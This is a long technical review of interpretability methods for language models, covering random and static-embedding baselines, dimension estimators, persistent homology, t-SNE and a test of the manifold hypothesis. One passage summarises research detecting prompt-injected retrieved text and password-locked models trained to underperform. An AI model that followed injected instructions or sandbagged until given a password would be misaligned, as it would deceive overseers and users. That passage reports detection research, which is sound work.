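Developers score the labels of sparse autoencoder features by checking whether a language model can use them to predict where each feature is active. Features from a random network should score badly. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and differed more in smaller ones.

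In one comparison, they replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh noise every time the token appeared, so that "bridge" had a different vector each time. The scores dropped to near chance. The random networks had apparently done well because the same word always produced the same vector, as in the sentiment experiment.

Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens, and this statistic did separate the trained model from the random ones. In the trained model the spread increased from layer to layer, as expected if later features represent more abstract things. In the random models it stayed low, with many features active on only one word or a few. A label such as "the word 'bridge'" describes such a feature accurately and is easy to score, but a model can have the feature without any training.

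The comparison also depends on how the researcher randomizes the network. Heap and colleagues drew random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and also tested the model's starting weights from before training. On several measures, the randomly drawn weights gave results closer to the trained model's than the starting weights did, probably because the scale of the weights changes a lot during training. A researcher who compares a trained model only with its starting weights could therefore mistake a change of scale for a learned feature. The results may not carry over to other kinds of data, since in earlier work on chess games, autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

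Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. In one baseline, the feature directions stay at random values throughout training. In another, they can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. On a test of targeted edits to the model, the baselines scored 0.73 and the fully trained autoencoders scored 0.72.

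However, the second baseline is less random than it sounds. A direction can have a similarity of 0.8 with its random start and 0.6 with something it learned from the data, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In the 2,304 dimensions of the main model tested, two random directions hardly ever have a similarity above 0.1. So real learning is possible within the limit, and the result is better evidence against the metrics than against the features.

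### Baselines without a language model

A *static word embedding* is one fixed vector per word, which programs such as word2vec learn from how often words appear near each other. A sentence's vector is the average of its words' vectors. Barenholtz's *World Properties without World Models* (2026) used these vectors to rerun four kinds of published analysis that had read places, dates, pain and emotions from language models.

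For almost 40,000 places, the static vectors predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, while Llama 2 7B reached about 0.87. Llama's vectors were far longer, but cutting them to 300 dimensions, the length of the static vectors, barely lowered its score.

Most of Llama 2's advantage came from putting places in the right country. Using the average position of each place's country as the prediction is enough to score about 0.96. Within countries, the correlation between Llama 2's predicted latitudes and the true ones was only 0.35, though for one set of static vectors it was 0.06. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of training and tested on it, every representation did worse than guessing the average position, which a map in any ordinary sense should beat.

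Another set of static vectors has one vector for each Wikipedia article, so two towns called Paris have separate vectors. These vectors reached an R² of 0.79, about the same as Pythia-2.8B. Llama 2 reached 0.89 to 0.90 on the same places, with a typical error of 758 km, compared with 2,448 km for the article vectors. The article vectors had an unfair advantage, since someone had already worked out which place each name meant.

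The results on inner states bear on claims about AI welfare. Static vectors separated sentences describing pain from matched control sentences with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for 25 language models. An earlier baseline that used only surface features such as keywords scored 0.73, which had made the language models look more exceptional than they were. The emotion analysis used stories whose writer was told never to name the emotion, though a story about grief can still contain words like "funeral" and "widow". Static vectors told 12 emotions apart in these stories with an average AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88.

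The static-vector baseline undermines the inference that a model has built more than word associations because a probe can read some information from its activations. Barenholtz doesn't conclude that language models lack internal models of the world. Static vectors are trained too and contain a great deal of real knowledge, so a probe result that only matches theirs doesn't show that a language model knows little. The baseline also has no bearing on experiments that change a model's activations and observe what it does next.

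### Concept geometry from random data

Random comparisons can also catch problems in the mathematics of a measure. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), by Park and colleagues, studied vectors taken from the matrix that converts a model's last activation into token scores, after whitening. It reported that, in the Gemma and Llama 3 model families, the vector for a broad concept such as "animal" is at right angles to the step from "animal" to "mammal". It also reported that categories such as mammal, bird and fish form the corners of a polytope, a shape with flat sides.

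In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (ICLR 2025), Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same code on material that should have no such structure. They made up five categories and filled each with around a hundred unrelated objects. The right angles and polytopes still appeared, as they did when a random matrix replaced the model's own. The directions for joy and sadness were also at right angles, although one would expect them to be opposite.

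Random vectors in high dimensions are usually nearly at right angles to each other. The cosine similarity of two random vectors with n coordinates averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. For Gemma 2B, whose representations have 2,048 coordinates, the standard deviation is 0.022. Whitening pushes vectors even further towards right angles.

An example adapted from the same post shows how the hierarchy follows. Take six tokens whose vectors a, b, c, d, e and f have length 1 and are all at right angles to each other. Declare the first three to be "bleggs", and represent "blegg" by their average, m = (a + b + c)/3. The step from "blegg" to the first token is a − m, and

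m · (a − m) = m · a − m · m = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

So "blegg" is at right angles to the step towards one of its members. The same is true for any three tokens, and therefore the right angle gives no information about whether the category is sensible. The polytopes have a similar explanation. Any five points form the corners of a solid shape unless they lie in a space of fewer than four dimensions, which almost never happens in 2,048 dimensions.

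This criticism applies to the statistic, and a better statistic can still find hierarchy. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, started from the fact that words with closely related meanings appear together more often. They proved that, under simple assumptions, the directions of greatest variation should first separate broad groups such as plants and animals, then finer ones such as birds and fish. They found this order in static word vectors and in Gemma 2B. Random vectors should not show it, since they vary about equally in all directions. The hierarchy therefore seems real, but because static vectors also show it, it need not come from anything special to large language models.

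### When a random network is the wrong comparison

Some researchers object that a random network can still contain real information about the input. Heap and colleagues accept this about their own results, noting that a random network performs a simple computation that may preserve or even strengthen patterns in the text, and that an autoencoder may be describing that computation correctly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly notes that the layers that did not beat the random copies still contain information about parts of speech, and that the test shows only that training had not detectably added to it.

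Whether a probe must be compared with random networks and static word vectors depends on the claim. A company that wants to detect conversations about explosives needs a probe that works on new conversations. It doesn't matter whether a random network would work as well, although if it did, a plain text classifier might be cheaper. The comparison is essential for the claim that a model has learned a map of the world, or that it represents its own pain, because these claims are about what training produced, while the raw score also reflects information that was already in the words.

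Another objection is that exploratory work needs no null hypothesis, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does exempt research meant to generate hypotheses rather than test them. Someone who plots activations to get ideas doesn't need to compare them with those of 100 random networks. The exemption ends once the plot is used as evidence for a claim about the model. The computation required is then seldom a good reason to skip the comparison, because shuffling labels reuses saved activations and a random network needs no training.

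## Measuring dimension, spread and shape

A model's activations at one layer form a cloud of points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Nobody can see this cloud directly, so researchers summarise it with numbers. Most of these numbers describe how many directions the cloud varies in, and a few describe its clusters and holes.

### Counting neighbours

The *intrinsic dimension* of a cloud is the number of independent directions in which it varies locally. A sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2, even when crumpled into a ball.

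Researchers estimate it from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If points lie evenly along a line, doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of neighbours inside. On a sheet, doubling the radius multiplies the number by four, and in a solid by eight. In general the count n(r) grows as r^d, so for a small radius r and a larger radius R

n(R) / n(r) = (R/r)^d, and therefore d = ln(n(R)/n(r)) / ln(R/r)

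*SupLID* (2025) gives the same derivation with volumes instead of counts. If a point has 10 neighbours within a distance of 1 and 80 within a distance of 2, d is ln(80/10) / ln 2, or 3.

Counting works badly when d is large. At d = 20, doubling the radius multiplies the count by about a million, so a ball with 10 neighbours in it would grow to hold about 10 million, while studies of activations often use only about 10,000 points. The *two-nearest-neighbour estimator*, or TwoNN, uses only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour (r₁) and its second-nearest (r₂). Suppose the density of points is roughly constant out to r₂. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius r₂, so the chance that it lies within some smaller radius r is (r/r₂)^d. It follows that the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ exceeds any number x with probability x^(−d), and that ln μ has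 an average of 1/d. Averaging ln μ over N points and inverting gives

d = N / (ln μ₁ + ln μ₂ + … + ln μ_N)

For example, five points might have ratios of 1.05, 1.10, 1.02, 1.08 and 1.04. The logarithms are 0.049, 0.095, 0.020, 0.077 and 0.039, which add up to 0.280, so d = 5/0.280, or about 18. High dimensions produce ratios close to 1 because a small increase in radius takes in another neighbour. Five points are far too few for a precise estimate, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 37 even if every assumption holds.

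The *maximum-likelihood estimator* uses k neighbours instead of two. If T_i is the distance from a point to its i-th nearest neighbour, the estimate at that point is

d = (k − 1) / (ln(T_k/T₁) + ln(T_k/T₂) + … + ln(T_k/T_(k−1)))

For four neighbours at distances 1.00, 1.05, 1.08 and 1.10, the logarithms are 0.095, 0.047 and 0.018, and d is 3/0.160, or about 19. TwoNN is the case k = 2 (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026, *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*). With a larger k, the formula gives a usable estimate of the dimension at a single point, called the *local dimension*. A third estimator, Gride, compares the distances to farther neighbours, such as the 32nd and 64th.

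"Intrinsic dimension" has a second meaning in machine learning. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) uses the term for the number of trainable parameters a model needs to fit a task, which is separate from the shape of the model's activations.

### The participation ratio

Other measures take in the whole cloud at once. The eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of its covariance matrix are the variances along its main directions, and the *participation ratio* is a soft count of them:

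PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If 100 directions have a variance of 1 and the rest have none, the participation ratio (PR) is 100²/100, or 100. Adding one more direction with a variance of 100 reduces it to 200²/10,100, or about 4. The outlier coordinates that cause much anisotropy can therefore dominate PR too, if they vary between inputs. Some researchers instead count how many directions it takes to cover 95% of the variance. Both measures are reasonable, but in this example the count is 91 while PR is about 4.

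Both measures count straight directions, and a curved cloud extends in more of them than its intrinsic dimension. A wire bent into a helix, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but extends in three directions. In *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2026) treated the tokens of each text as a cloud. They found a local dimension of about 10 and estimated the linear dimension at about 60. The estimate of 60 is indirect, because it is the number of directions whose share of the variance correlated best with the local dimension.

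Small samples make the participation ratio too low. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derived an approximate rule for P inputs and Q coordinates, both sampled at random:

1/(measured PR) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/(true PR)

A researcher can save every coordinate in a language model, so the middle term hardly matters. If the true value is 200, then 100 inputs give a measured value of about 67 and 1,000 inputs give about 167. Two sets of prompts with identical spread could give very different measured values just because one set is larger.

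The bias comes from terms in the calculation that use the same input twice, and Chun and colleagues' corrected estimator leaves those terms out. They tried it on Llama 3 with 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With only a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected measure was much too low, but it rose and fell across layers in roughly the right pattern.

### How the estimates fail

The rule that neighbour counts grow as r^d holds only over a limited range of distances. At very short distances, a slightly noisy line is as thick as it is long, so its estimated dimension is too high. At long distances, the line may curve back towards itself. The usual remedy is to vary the neighbourhood size and look for a range where the estimate barely changes. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reviews this approach, but most local estimators fix the number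 of neighbours instead.

The choice of neighbourhood size can reverse a conclusion. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization* (2026) reports strong correlations between the local dimension of models' representations and how well the models generalise, but only for small neighbourhoods. With larger neighbourhoods, the correlations weakened and sometimes changed sign, a pattern found with three estimators.

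Noise can make a dimension estimate far too high. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) tests TwoNN on 500 points from spheres of known dimension, from 1 to 8, placed in a 32-dimensional space with a little noise. The estimates were about 2 to 18 times too high, including 18.7 for a true dimension of 1. The average error exceeded a 50% limit set beforehand, so the paper draws no conclusions from its estimates on real activations. More studies could run this check with their own sample size and number of coordinates.

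When the true dimension is high, estimates of it are usually too low. Schulte and Rügamer found that TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator fall further below the true dimension as it increases. Researchers often describe their estimates as lower bounds for this reason, but noisy data can make the estimates too high.

Both estimators also assume that the points are independent random draws. *IdEst* (2026) shows that for evenly spaced points along a helix, tested with up to 200 points, the TwoNN estimate heads towards infinity as the number of points grows. The reason is easier to see on a straight line, where every interior point has two nearest neighbours at exactly the same distance, so μ is 1 and ln μ is zero. Only the two end points, with μ = 2, add to the sum of ln μ, so 200 points give an estimated dimension of 200/(2 ln 2), or about 144, although a line has dimension 1.

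Real activations are less regular than that, but estimators still disagree on them. Pedashenko and colleagues compared four estimators on 172,750 texts. Every pair had a correlation above 0.45, and TwoNN was the furthest from the others. The researchers excluded texts under 150 tokens because estimates on short texts were too unstable.

Even a perfect estimate of intrinsic dimension would leave most of the shape unknown. A flat sheet, the surface of a ball and ten separate discs all have dimension 2.

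### Clusters and holes

*Persistent homology* can distinguish those three. The researcher joins every pair of points closer than some distance ε, fills in a triangle wherever three points are all joined to each other, and tracks the clusters and loops as ε grows from zero. The result is a *barcode*, which has one bar for each cluster or loop, running from the ε at which it appears to the ε at which it disappears.

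Four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 form four clusters at ε = 0. At ε = 1, edges connect neighbouring corners, so the clusters merge into one and a loop appears. At ε ≈ 1.41, edges also connect opposite corners and triangles fill in the loop, so the loop's bar runs from 1 to about 1.41. Long bars suggest real structure, while short ones often come from noise.

Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, used this method on six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. Each input combined a user's request with a retrieved block of text, which contained hidden instructions in the "poisoned" inputs. At each layer studied, they drew 64 random samples of 4,096 last-token activations from the clean inputs and 64 from the poisoned ones, and computed a barcode for each sample.

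In the poisoned clouds, points joined at greater distances. These clouds usually had fewer loops, which lasted longer, although the number of loops did not differ consistently between clean and poisoned clouds in the 70-billion-parameter model. A logistic regression on summaries of the barcodes separated clean clouds from poisoned ones with 100% accuracy in every model. Fay and colleagues also found the pattern in models they had trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a password.

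The perfect accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. The classifier sorts clouds of 4,096 activations, so it could not flag a single attack as it arrives. The 64 clouds required 262,144 draws from a data set of just over 62,000 examples, so the test clouds must have shared many activations with the training clouds. A standard linear classifier using single activations from Mistral 7B was also right at least 99.5% of the time in each of the five layers compared. Fay and colleagues accept that linear methods separate the two groups well, and offer the barcodes as a description of how the groups differ. The difference could have a fairly mundane cause, since every poisoned input contains an extra task.

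### Dimension across layers

The best-known finding about dimension in language models is that it peaks in the early or middle layers. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, studied five models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B and Pythia 6.9B. They took 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens, in batches of 10,000, from each of three text collections and kept the last token's activation at every layer. They chose the neighbourhood size by looking for a plateau in the estimated dimension.

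The estimates were in the tens, in a space of 4,096 dimensions. In four of the models, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20 of 32. In the fifth, OPT, it ran from about layer 17 to 23. The peak was much lower when the words came in random order, and it was absent in untrained models. These comparisons are convincing evidence that the peak depends on both training and coherent text. The peak falls roughly where probes for grammar and meaning begin to work reasonably well.

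A peak in estimated dimension may not be a peak in true dimension. Schulte and Rügamer prove that true intrinsic dimension can't increase from one layer to the next, because each layer can stretch distances by at most some fixed factor, and no such function can turn a line into a surface. Yet when they ran 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, the estimates rose in the early layers of all three. For language models the true dimension is always zero, because a finite vocabulary gives a finite number of inputs of any given length, and a finite set of points has dimension zero.

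They attribute the rise in estimated dimension to the distances to near and far neighbours, which increase by similar amounts in the early layers. If a point's two nearest neighbours move from 1.00 and 1.10 to 2.00 and 2.10, the ratio falls from 1.10 to 1.05 and the estimate rises from about 10 to about 20. The profile closely follows the entropy of the covariance eigenvalues, which measures how evenly the variance is spread over straight directions. Schulte and Rügamer suggest interpreting the profile as a measure of this evenness.

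The proof concerns dimension at vanishingly small distances, though, which nobody measures. If a representation were shaped like a ribbon a metre long and a millimetre wide, estimates at most scales would put its dimension at about 1. Widening it to half a metre would be a real change and would raise the estimates to about 2, but its true dimension would be 2 throughout. So the peak that Cheng and colleagues found probably marks a real event in the model's processing, but "the model uses more dimensions here" is a poor description of it.

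Other studies find different profiles. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which mainly studies Qwen3, reports that dimension falls in the middle layers while models solve mathematics problems. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (Hadfield, 2026) uses a new estimator and reports a decrease through the layers of BERT and a small DeepSeek model. These results don't necessarily contradict the peak. Zhang and colleagues' points are successive steps within generated answers, many from the same problem, while Cheng and colleagues used one point for each text. In a reasoning trace, a point's nearest neighbour may be the step before it.

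Profiles also differ by type of word. Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026), in *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, analysed 539 documents with four models and found that the dimension rises and falls earlier for function words, such as "the", than for content words. Very different clouds can have the same dimension, so they also measured how much each word's neighbours change between layers. Using both sets of measurements, they separated function words from content words with 88% accuracy, compared with 59% when they shuffled each word's measurements.

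### Model size, genre and reasoning traces

Larger models have more coordinates but not much more intrinsic dimension. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) found intrinsic dimensions of 5 to 38 in models with 768 to 4,096 coordinates, regardless of model size. In Llama models, lower dimension in the last layer was weakly associated with better performance. Pedashenko and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension increased slightly with size within a model family.

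Genre had a clearer effect in their data. The dimension averaged about 8 for scientific writing, 9 for encyclopedic text, and 10.5 for fiction and opinion, and the order was nearly the same for all three models. The dimension was higher for texts with more varied vocabulary and less repetition, and scientific prose repeats its terms a lot. A researcher comparing the dimension of honest and deceptive answers, for example, would therefore need to match them for style.

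In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) analysed more than 25,000 reasoning traces from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. On legal problems, the number of directions covering 95% of the variance fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger. It hardly changed in science (237 and 235) and stayed at 501 in mathematics. Local dimension was about 20 to 25 throughout. Anderson concludes that scale "restructures" legal reasoning.

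The value 501 appears three times, which is odd and may reflect a ceiling in the analysis, since the count can't exceed the number of vectors or any limit set in the software. If so, the true values could be higher, and the lack of change in mathematics would not be evidence that the true value stayed the same. The two models also come from different releases, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, so size was not the only difference.

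### Local dimension and truthfulness

In *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2024), Yin, Srinivasa and Chang proposed that false answers have a higher local dimension than true ones. They reasoned that a false continuation mixes the patterns of human text in the prompt with different patterns from the model. They used Llama 2 7B and 13B to answer 2,000 questions from each of four data sets. For each answer, they estimated the dimension around its last activation from 500 neighbours, correcting for uneven density. They counted an answer as true if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer.

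Local dimension had an average AUROC of 0.746 for the smaller model and 0.764 for the larger. The best alternative was *semantic entropy*, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. It scored 0.694 and 0.736. A classifier trained on the activations reached about 0.62. Local dimension had a modest lead and needed no labelled examples. The lead was less consistent when the prompt included worked examples. With those prompts, semantic entropy did slightly better on one data set for the larger model (0.781 against 0.769).

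Later papers report weak results for the idea. *Density Ridge Selective Prediction for LLM and VLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) compares several families of detector, and the group containing local dimension and persistent homology came last, below the probability the model assigned to its answer. The paper proposes a rival method, which may have biased the comparison, but there is no obvious reason for that bias to favour the plain probability. For image generators, *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports AUROCs of only 0.57 to 0.66 on four data sets.

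Length is a possible confounder because false answers tend to be longer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that length alone often detects them as well as more sophisticated detectors do. *PARALLAX* (2026) compares high-scoring detectors on Llama 3.3 70B with an embedding of the text alone. On two data sets, one detector clearly beat chance but did worse than the text embedding.

A fair test measures what activations add to the information already in the output. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined the output signals into one strong baseline and then added activations. AUROC rose by about 0.004 for open-ended answers and 0.039 for multiple choice. They did not single out local dimension, but it is computed from the activations, so it is unlikely to add much more than they do. At present, local dimension is a weak sign that an answer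 is wrong and no evidence that the model knows it is wrong.

### Two-dimensional maps

Many papers illustrate their results with maps made by t-SNE or UMAP, two methods that plot high-dimensional points in two dimensions. t-SNE converts the distances around each point into probabilities, with higher probabilities for closer neighbours, then arranges the points on the map so that their probabilities match the original ones as closely as possible. It produces a map for any data, even data with no structure, without a null hypothesis or a p-value.

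*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that any clustered t-SNE map could have come from data with almost no clusters. The proof uses the fact that adding the same constant to every squared distance in the data doesn't change which maps t-SNE can produce. Suppose the data has two clusters, with points 1 apart within a cluster and 2 apart between clusters. The *silhouette score*, a standard measure of separation, is the difference between those two distances divided by the larger, or 0.5. Adding 100 to the squared distances turns the distances into √101 and √104, about 10.05 and 10.20. The score drops to 0.015, but t-SNE can still draw the same two clusters.

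Very similar data can also produce very different maps. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points all at the same distance from each other, changed the squared distances by 1% or less, and got strikingly different maps. In another case, adding a single point at the centre of the data made two real clusters disappear from the map. Bergam and colleagues also prove that t-SNE cannot show one point as far away from all the others, which is a problem for anyone looking for unusual inputs.

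*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reports that distances between clusters are also unreliable in both UMAP and t-SNE plots. It still rates the two methods as the most suitable for spotting clusters by eye, and earlier proofs show that t-SNE displays round, well-separated clusters when they exist. The plots are therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses. If prompts about explosives form a separate cluster in a plot, the researcher can collect new prompts, compute the silhouette score from their original activations, and compare it with the scores from shuffled labels.

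## Testing whether token embeddings lie on a smooth surface

UMAP fits a smooth surface to any data, even if the data have sharp corners or change dimension from place to place. Many other analyses of language models assume that the vectors lie on or near such a surface. Researchers call this the *manifold hypothesis*. Robinson and colleagues tested it as a null hypothesis on the token embeddings of four models. Their paper contains a statistical test, a theorem and a prediction about how models behave, and some later papers have treated the prediction as a finding.

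### Manifolds, fiber bundles and reach

A *manifold* is a shape that looks like flat space of some fixed dimension when seen close enough around any point. The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional manifold. A figure eight is not a manifold, because its crossing looks like an X rather than a single line at any magnification. Such points are called *singularities*, and they also include cusps, which are sharp tips, and pinch points, like the joins in a string of sausages.

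A *fiber bundle* allows for extra small-scale variation. It has a large shape, the *base*, with a copy of the same small shape, the *fiber*, at every point. In a long strip of paper, the base is the line along its length and the fiber is the short line across it. Robinson and colleagues suggest thinking of the base as signal and the fiber as mostly noise. A manifold is a special case of a fiber bundle, so evidence against a fiber bundle is also evidence against a manifold.

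The *reach* of a surface is how far one can move away from it before more than one point on it is nearest. A circle of radius 5 has a reach of 5, because all its points are equally near to the centre. Two flat parallel sheets 1 unit apart have a reach of 0.5, because a point halfway between them is equally near to both. A small reach means that the surface bends sharply or comes close to itself.

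### Slopes of neighbour counts

The test relies on the same rule as many dimension estimators, that the neighbour count n(r) grows as r^d. Taking logarithms gives

log n(r) = d log r + constant

so a graph of log count against log radius is a straight line with slope d.

On a fiber bundle the line has a corner. Take a strip 2 units wide and draw discs around a point on its centre line. A disc of radius 0.5 covers an area of 0.79 and a disc of radius 1 covers 3.14, four times as much, so the slope is 2. Larger discs stick out over both edges. Discs of radius 10 and 20 cover about 40 and 80 units of the strip, so the slope has fallen to 1. Robinson and colleagues prove a general version of this. If ρ is the radius at which the ball around a token first sticks out of the shape, the volume inside the ball grows like

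r^(dimension of the whole shape) up to ρ, and

volume at ρ + constant × (r − ρ)^(dimension of the base) beyond ρ.

The base has fewer dimensions than the whole shape, so the slope should fall at the corner. A rise would contradict the fiber bundle.

For each token, the researchers count neighbours at increasing radii and look for up to two changes in slope. They reject the manifold hypothesis at that token if the slope changes significantly in either direction, using a significance cut-off of 0.001. If the slope rises significantly, at either the smaller or the larger radius, they also reject the fiber bundle hypothesis. The analysis took about 12 hours per model on an old desktop processor, nearly all of it spent computing distances between tokens.

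Three GPT-2 tokens illustrate the possible outcomes, although none passes the cut-off. The graph for "#" is straight, with a slope of about 53. The slope for "¢" changes once, at a radius of about 3.9, in the direction a fiber bundle allows. The slope for "$" changes at radii of 3.8 and 4.0, rising the second time.

With a slope of 53, the number of neighbours doubles whenever the radius grows by 1.3%, so a graph like this covers only a narrow range of radii, roughly 3.6 to 4.0 for these three tokens. The theorem describes what happens at very small radii, where these tokens have few neighbours.

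At larger radii, uneven spacing can look like a singularity. Suppose the points on a straight line have a density of 1 per unit of length within a distance of 1 from some token, and 10 per unit beyond that. The token has 2 neighbours within a distance of 1 and 22 within a distance of 2, which gives a slope of about 3.5 even though the line is smooth and one-dimensional. A rising slope could therefore just mean that the token is in a sparse region next to a dense cluster.

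### The rejected tokens

The four models are GPT-2, Mistral-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Llemma-7B, a model for mathematics. The table gives the number of tokens for which the tests reject each hypothesis, and the number of rejections expected if every token satisfied the manifold hypothesis and there were no correction for running many tests.

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejections | Expected by chance at 0.001 | Fiber bundle rejections (smaller, larger radius) |
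|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 50 | 12, 7 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 32 | 0, 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 32 | 1, 2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 50 | 0, 0 |

Robinson and colleagues call a token *irregular* if their test rejects the manifold hypothesis at that token. GPT-2's irregular tokens include "Xan", "chemist", "laughable", "Disney" and "uddled". The GPT-2 list includes "laughable" and "Thankfully" twice each, with different p-values, so it may contain only 66 distinct tokens. Llemma's list includes "clojure" (a programming language), "Leopold" and "though". Mistral's includes "ember", "monitor" and several Chinese characters, and Pythia's includes "psychotic", "Hebrew" and "1990".

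The paper's summary of these lists does not match them very well. According to the summary, GPT-2's irregular tokens can only begin a word, but the appendix marks only 45 of the 68 that way. That share is hard to interpret without the corresponding share for GPT-2's whole vocabulary. The summary describes Pythia's irregular tokens as nearly all fragments or meaningless strings, but about half are ordinary words or names, such as "reasonable", "chairman" and "Austria". It also reports that the fiber bundle hypothesis fails more often at larger radii, but the counts add up to 13 rejections at smaller radii and 10 at larger ones.

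Robinson and colleagues suggest that some irregularities come from words with several meanings. "Affect" and "monitor" can each be a noun or a verb, and "aunder" is part of "launder", which has different meanings for clothes and money. This is plausible, but many common English words have more than one meaning. Comparing the irregular tokens with a random sample of the same size, matched for frequency, would show whether ambiguous words are more common among the irregular ones.

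### How many of the rejections are real?

If all of the about 165,000 tokens satisfied the manifold hypothesis, a cut-off of 0.001 would produce about 165 false rejections. The actual number of rejections is 195. The interpretation of the counts therefore depends on whether the p-values have already been corrected for multiple testing. A caption in the paper states that they have, but neither the main text nor the appendix explains how.

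The individual p-values in the appendix give some evidence that they were not corrected for multiple testing. Of the 195 rejections, 147 have a p-value between 0.0001 and 0.001, and 48 have one below 0.0001. If every token were perfectly regular, uncorrected tests would produce about 148 in the first range and 16 in the second by chance. The observed counts therefore fit uncorrected p-values if most of the rejections were false and about 30 were real. This evidence is not conclusive, because corrected p-values could match the counts by coincidence, and the calculation assumes that the test's p-values are accurate when they are very small.

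Each neighbour count includes all the neighbours at smaller radii, so successive points on the graph of count against radius are correlated. A test that treated these points as independent would produce p-values that are too small.

If the p-values are uncorrected, the simplest correction is to multiply each one by the number of tokens in the model. Seven tokens would still have p-values below 0.05: "Xan" and "chemist" in GPT-2, "clojure", "agu" and a Cyrillic token in Llemma, "CV" in Mistral, and "psychotic" in Pythia. Only "clojure" would stay below 0.001. Every model would still have at least one irregular token, so the claim that no model's embeddings are regular everywhere would hold at the 0.05 level. The claim that the null hypothesis is "frequently rejected" would no longer hold, and neither would any pattern in the lists.

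Llemma and Mistral have the same set of tokens but share no identifiable irregular token, which Robinson and colleagues take as a sign that training affects each model differently. If the irregular tokens were false positives, this comparison would also stop being evidence for that conclusion, because two lists of false positives would have little overlap anyway.

The paper's most striking picture is no stronger as evidence. It shows Mistral's embeddings near "ember", reduced from 4,096 dimensions to three, with apparent cusps at "ember" and "P" and apparent pinch points at ":" and "ly". Of these four tokens, only "ember" is on Mistral's list of rejections, and its p-value would be 0.064 after the simple correction. The reduction to three dimensions can also create pinch points that do not exist in the original space.

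### What a rejection rules out

Any finite set of points lies on some smooth surface. Even a single smooth curve could pass through all of GPT-2's embeddings, though it would have to bend very sharply. The manifold hypothesis is therefore testable only with a limit on how sharply the surface may bend, and the reach sets this limit. The null hypothesis is that the tokens near a given token lie on a manifold with at least a certain reach.

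The test is valid only at radii below the reach, as the two parallel sheets show. A ball around a point on one sheet contains only that sheet until its radius is 1, when it touches the second sheet and the slope jumps from 2 to 4, even though both sheets are flat. If a researcher sets the reach too high, the test will reject surfaces that have no singularity.

Robinson and colleagues set the reach by inspecting the graphs for a random sample of tokens. They say that reach is hard to estimate from data, and that any manifold that fits the data well must be highly curved if the true reach is smaller than their estimate. A rejection therefore means that the surface is either singular or sharply curved, and they argue that either would make distances along it unreliable. But choosing the range of radii by eye from the same data adds error that the p-values do not include. Repeating the test with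 several values of the reach would show how much the number of rejections depends on it.

A rejection also doesn't identify the structure that exists instead, and the lack of a rejection at some 99.9% of tokens is uninformative.

There is better evidence that the embeddings don't lie on a single surface with the same dimension everywhere. In GPT-2, the estimated local dimension at larger radii is 8 or less for a quarter of tokens and 32 or more for another quarter. The distribution across tokens has at least three peaks, and in a poster about the paper Robinson and colleagues associate them with different kinds of token: numbers, months and similar terms, single English words, and mostly word fragments. Random error in the estimates would not obviously produce differences between kinds of token. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* also reports a range of intrinsic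 dimensions across tokens, using a different measure.

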